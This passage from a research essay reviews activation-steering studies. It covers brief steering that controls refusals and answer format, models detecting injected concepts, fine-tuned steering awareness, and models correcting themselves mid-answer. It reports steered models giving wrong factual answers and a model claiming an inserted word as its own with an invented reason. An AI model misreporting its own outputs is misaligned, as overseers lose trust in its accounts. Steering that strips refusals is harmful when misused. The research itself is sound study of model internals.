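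This vector depends on the query, and every later token has its own query. The match still holds if the new query differs from the old one only in directions perpendicular to W_K(h_p − h_t) and W_K r, a condition that excludes at most two dimensions. For other queries, the error is at most a constant times the distance from the set of queries where the match holds. Longer prompts and more steered tokens can add conditions, making the match harder to keep.

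The proof covers one head in one layer and holds other activations fixed. It also leaves out the model's encoding of word order and its rescaling of activations, and a single vector may not work for several heads. The proof is consistent with the other proof that steering almost never reproduces a prompt's activations exactly, because a head can give the same output from different activations.

Zhu and Zhu tested the theory on the complete attention computation of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. When they fitted a vector to match a prompt's effect, the error was very small for queries in the matching set and larger for queries farther from it. The error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. In the safety case, the fitted vectors pointed partly in the same direction as an ordinary difference-of-means vector.

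### Steering for one to five tokens

They then asked a second question, whether brief steering can control a whole answer. They added a difference-of-means vector at the last token of the prompt, and in some runs at the next four tokens too, then let the model continue without steering. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

The five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, write positively, write politely, and end a mathematical solution with the answer either in a box or in plain text. Zhu and Zhu measured how much steering reduced the model's abilities, using multiple-choice questions for the first three tasks and the accuracy of the mathematical answers for the other two. They used 50 tuning examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy.

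Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and generally preserved more accuracy, though steering throughout gave stronger control in some cases. The pattern also held for a second kind of steering, which changes an activation's angle but not its length. Prompts did well on positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusals and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so a prompt asking for plain text works against that tendency.

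Steering more strongly could partly make up for steering at fewer tokens. According to the theory, steering a single token can imitate steering several at strength λ if its strength is λ times the total attention those several tokens receive, divided by the attention the single token receives. Of the strengths tested in OLMo 3 7B, this one gave the smallest average difference in the attention heads' outputs between the two kinds of steering.

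In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then refused without further steering. Starting with "Sorry" could explain the rest of the refusal, just as making a model begin with "Here" was often enough to prevent one. The choice between a boxed and a plain answer is harder to explain this way because it comes after long reasoning, although something in the reasoning may already suggest one format.

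In the coin-toss experiments, the researchers supplied new tosses, which removed most of the effect of steering a model once. Here the model wrote the new text itself after steering, so the text was probably consistent with the vector, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

### Altered activations or altered text

Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't show how the effect lasts. It could last through the words the model has written or through the cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens that the model uses when processing later ones. Steering a token alters its stored key and value, which could influence the text hundreds of tokens later even if steering had not changed any of the words in between.

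A researcher could separate the effect of the steered text from the effect of the steered prompt's cache by having the model write two 50-token texts, one after steering only the last prompt token and one without steering. The model would then continue each text twice without further steering, once with a cache from the steered prompt and once with a clean cache.

| First 50 tokens | Clean cache | Steered cache |
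|---|---|---|
| From the unsteered run | No steering | Effect of the activations alone |
| From the steered run | Effect of the text alone | Both, as in brief steering |

If the text alone reproduces the full effect, brief steering is by then equivalent to putting those 50 tokens in the prompt, and the model's estimates of what caused them should change as they would after any observation. If the cached activations alone reproduce it, the model is carrying forward a changed state. The two effects may not be additive, because text that conflicts with the cached activations could weaken their influence, so the experiment needs all four combinations of text and activations.

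*VERS* (2026) compares the two cells in the bottom row. It steers a reasoning model at the paragraph breaks of its answers to reduce expressions of doubt. To isolate the cache, it runs the same 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the vector and once without. About 1% of the tokens come directly after a steered break, and their probabilities change by a median factor of 793. At all other tokens, any difference between the two runs must come through the cache.

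### Models that report an injected concept

Steering could also leave signs of the intervention in the activations, whereas a do-operation leaves no sign of where the new value came from. If the model detects the intervention, steering has changed more than its target. For example, a character might remark on their sudden change of mood, and the story would then go differently than if they were simply gloomy.

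*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report steering. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for one of 50 random words, such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the word correctly.

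Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected the injected vector in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without a vector. The vectors also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the vector. Ordinary steering experiments include no such explanation, so detection may be rare in them. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models tested, did best, so newer models may detect steering more often.

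In those trials, the vector stayed in place while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested the effect of the cache alone. They fixed the text of the first exchange in a conversation, steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed that text, and then asked it whether someone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with steering and 0.2% without. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activations, the probability rose to 39.9% with steering and 0.8% without.

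The text was the same with and without steering, so the difference must have come through the cache. Altered activations can therefore affect a later answer even when the text is unchanged. The model could also often tell which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, though it never identified cats or bread. The size of the effect depended heavily on the prompt and the model, and in Llama-3.3-70B the same document made detection less accurate.

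Low detection rates may also reflect how models learn to answer such questions. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing directions associated with refusal raised detection in Gemma 3 27B from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%.

A model that detects something odd has not necessarily detected steering. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these trials as injections too. When Singh and colleagues added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably distinguish these trials from real injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues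 also found that a prompt wrongly describing the steering as fine-tuning worked about as well as an accurate one.

If the model could tell that a vector had made the speaker truthful, it would have no reason to think the speaker more likely to be an expert, just as with the truth serum. Accurate detection could therefore make steering more like a do-operation in its effect on the model's estimate of the speaker's expertise, even though a do-operation should leave nothing to detect. If the model detects only that something is unusual, that doesn't explain away the truthfulness, and the model may infer an unusual speaker or a strange prompt.

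Lindsey also ran a test closer to the distinction Ortega and colleagues want models to make between their own outputs and everything else. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually answered that it was an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the word, the model more often claimed the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to identify which words are its own, so steering them can make it claim words it didn't write.

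### Models that correct themselves while steered

A model trained to detect steering can still be swayed by it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of concepts that weren't in its training, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, with no false reports on unsteered prompts. But when they steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the fine-tuned versions gave those answers more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering made the originals incoherent, while the fine-tuned versions stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

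Models sometimes resist steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering every generated token towards an unrelated concept. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions, it began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering continued.

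Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models restarted and improved on their first attempt in less than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject after going off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

The model can restart an answer without detecting the vector. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of steered answers into an unsteered model and let it continue, which is the text-alone condition in the table above. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. These beginnings came from answers that the steered model had gone on to correct, so they may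 have been unusually easy to recognise as mistakes. Even so, the text alone was enough to prompt corrections, and continued steering made them rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

Text the model wrote under steering can therefore reinforce the steering or counteract it. A gloomy sentence in the anonymous diary fits one of the two authors and makes that author more probable. A passage about body positions in an explanation of probability fits almost no competent author except one who has made a mistake and is about to correct it, so it makes a correction more probable.

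After a correction, the new text should help keep the answer on topic despite the vector. McKenzie and colleagues measured this effect in 447 self-corrected answers by scoring the relevance of the steered text under three conditions. It scored 8.7 with no text before it, 30.4 after a relevant passage from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 in the model's own text after a correction. Ordinary relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which indicates what to avoid, or from activations that persist after it. Running the corrected text through the model again with a clean cache, then steering the continuation as before, would help separate these explanations.
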